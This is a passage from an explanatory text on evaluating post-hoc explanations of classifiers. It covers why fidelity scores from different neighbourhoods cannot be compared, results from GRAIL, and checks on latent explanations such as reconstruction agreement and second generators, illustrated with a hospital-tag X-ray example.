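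He and Gori (2026), in *Counterfactual Contrastive Analysis*, go furthest by leaving out the classifier. Their method learns what distinguishes scans of patients from scans of healthy people and swaps only those factors, to avoid the classifier's biases. The resulting images may describe the disease well, but they cannot explain why b made a particular diagnosis.

### Why fidelity scores cannot be compared

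Latent methods often report higher fidelity than LIME, but each method is scored on its own neighbours. A surrogate that always returns the same label scores 95% if b gives that label to 95% of the neighbours, and 50% if b gives it to half of them. Sarpong and Commey propose a checklist for reporting assumptions about the neighbourhood along with the explanation, but reporting them in full doesn't make scores from different neighbourhoods comparable.

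The choice of test inputs can even reverse a ranking. *GRAIL* (Menadjiev, Shen and colleagues, 2026) explains classifiers of time series such as heartbeats. Its method divides the prediction among stretches of the signal, using a generator to redraw the stretches it removes. The paper scores each explanation by the rank correlation between each stretch's importance and b's response to its removal. For this test, it removes stretches in two ways, with the generator and with a neutral replacement that need not look realistic.

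| | Artificial signals, generator | Artificial signals, neutral | Heartbeats, generator | Heartbeats, neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRAIL | 0.872 | −0.184 | 0.828 | 0.374 |
| KernelSHAP | −0.227 | 0.491 | 0.662 | 0.478 |
| Integrated gradients | −0.288 | 0.568 | 0.518 | 0.426 |

On the artificial signals, GRAIL is by far the best method under one test and the worst under the other. Menadjiev and colleagues call this teaching to the test. The two tests agree more closely on heartbeats, but GRAIL still leads only when the test uses GRAIL's own generator for the removal.

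They also swapped the generator on artificial signals. The score under neutral removal was −0.092 with a Gaussian process, 0.335 with a variational autoencoder and 0.439 with a diffusion model. Under removal by the generator, the ranking reversed, with scores of 0.662, 0.610 and 0.430 respectively, although the diffusion model ran with far fewer samples. XPROA's results on text depended just as heavily on the choice of autoencoder.

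#### A fairer test

A fairer comparison would use the same inputs for every method:

1. Before running any method, choose three sets of test inputs near x: real inputs, direct edits of x, and outputs of a generator that none of the methods uses.
2. Run b on all of them, without reconstructing them first.
3. Use each surrogate to predict b's answers. A latent surrogate g predicts g(E(u)) for a test input u.
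4. Report the error on each set separately, next to the error of always predicting b(x).

In the hospital example, the scan with the mark and a milder shadow would be one of the direct edits. Its code contains no trace of the mark, so the latent surrogate would predict "healthy" and be wrong.

Averaging the three errors would hide important differences between them, since the sets correspond to different purposes. The test can also compare methods only on edits that all their surrogates can represent. LIME's surrogate for images, for example, takes a list of segments as its input, so it can't make a prediction for a digit that has moved sideways. Using black boxes with a planted cue, like those of Sun and colleagues, avoids this problem because the right answer is known in advance.

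### Checks on a latent explanation

#### Comparing b(x) with b(D(E(x)))

Comparing b's output on the original input with its output on the reconstruction takes two queries and should be done before every latent explanation. It is better to compare probabilities than labels. In the hospital example, b labels both the input and its reconstruction "pneumonia", but the probability falls from 0.99 to 0.73, which shows that the reconstruction has lost something b uses.

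The check does not identify what was lost, and equal outputs can arise for different reasons. *Trusting Right Predictions for Wrong Reasons* (2026) compared three models on the same lung scans. Their predictions correlated above 0.99, but their LIME explanations correlated below 0.26. Some of that gap may be due to LIME's instability, but matching predictions are weak evidence of which parts of a scan produced them. The check also cannot detect the effect of a cue that x lacks. A scan without the hospital mark can pass perfectly, even though b would have given a different output had the mark been there.

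Menadjiev and colleagues go beyond detecting the loss by treating the difference between each stretch of signal and its reconstruction as a separate feature, which their method can switch on or off and assign credit to. Applied to the scan, this would credit whatever the generator could not reproduce in one corner, and the user would still have to look there to find the mark. Adding the lost detail back to every neighbour would not be enough, because the mark would then never vary and the surrogate could not measure its effect.

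#### Reconstruction error by subgroup

An average can hide a group for which the generator is useless. Suppose b gives the scan and its reconstruction the same label for 98% of common cases but only 50% of a rare group that makes up 2% of patients. The overall agreement is still 97%. Reporting the reconstruction error and this agreement for each group would reveal the problem.

Someone has to define the groups first, and they may not know which group matters, such as patients scanned on a particular machine. Pixel error alone is also a poor guide, because it counts every pixel equally and so rises by only 0.003 when the hospital mark disappears.

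#### A second generator

If two generators lead to different explanations of the same prediction, at least one explanation depends on its generator. Agreement is weaker evidence that the explanations describe the model, because two autoencoders trained on the same scans with the same squared error would probably both erase the mark. The second generator should therefore be of a different kind, such as an inpainting network, which leaves most of the original scan untouched.

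A generator can be unsound even when the explanations score well. In *GRAIL*, the Gaussian process's uncertainty estimates were inaccurate even on the data where the explanations scored best.

#### A raw-space method alongside

A raw-space method keeps the details that an autoencoder loses, and it can separate features that always vary together in real data. But it can miss a cue that is split across its segments, and the model b may respond to the masking itself. If a raw-space and a latent-space explanation disagree, that alone does not show which is right.

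Gradient-based saliency maps need particular care. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, trained some classifiers of hand X-rays to rely on a hospital tag and others to ignore it. They compared the saliency maps for tagged scans with an ideal map that marks only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. The maps scored 0.65 to 0.81 for classifiers that relied on the tag, and still scored 0.46 to 0.61 for those that ignored it.

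A direct experiment can show whether a classifier relies on the tag. Adebayo and colleagues pasted the tag onto scans without one and measured how often the prediction changed to the class associated with the tag. They classed a classifier as relying on the tag if this happened more than 85% of the time, and as normal if it happened less than 10% of the time. The experiment needs no surrogate or generator, but someone must already suspect that the tag matters.

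That suspicion may not come from the explanations. Adebayo and colleagues asked 200 participants how strongly, from 1 to 5, they would recommend dog-breed classifiers, some of which relied on an irrelevant cue. Participants who had not been warned about such cues gave these classifiers a median rating of 4 without explanations and 3 with any of three kinds of explanation, so they became more doubtful but did not clearly reject them. Among those who had been warned, the only group that clearly rejected them, with a median of 2, saw explanations from a method that tests b's dependence on concepts the user names in advance.
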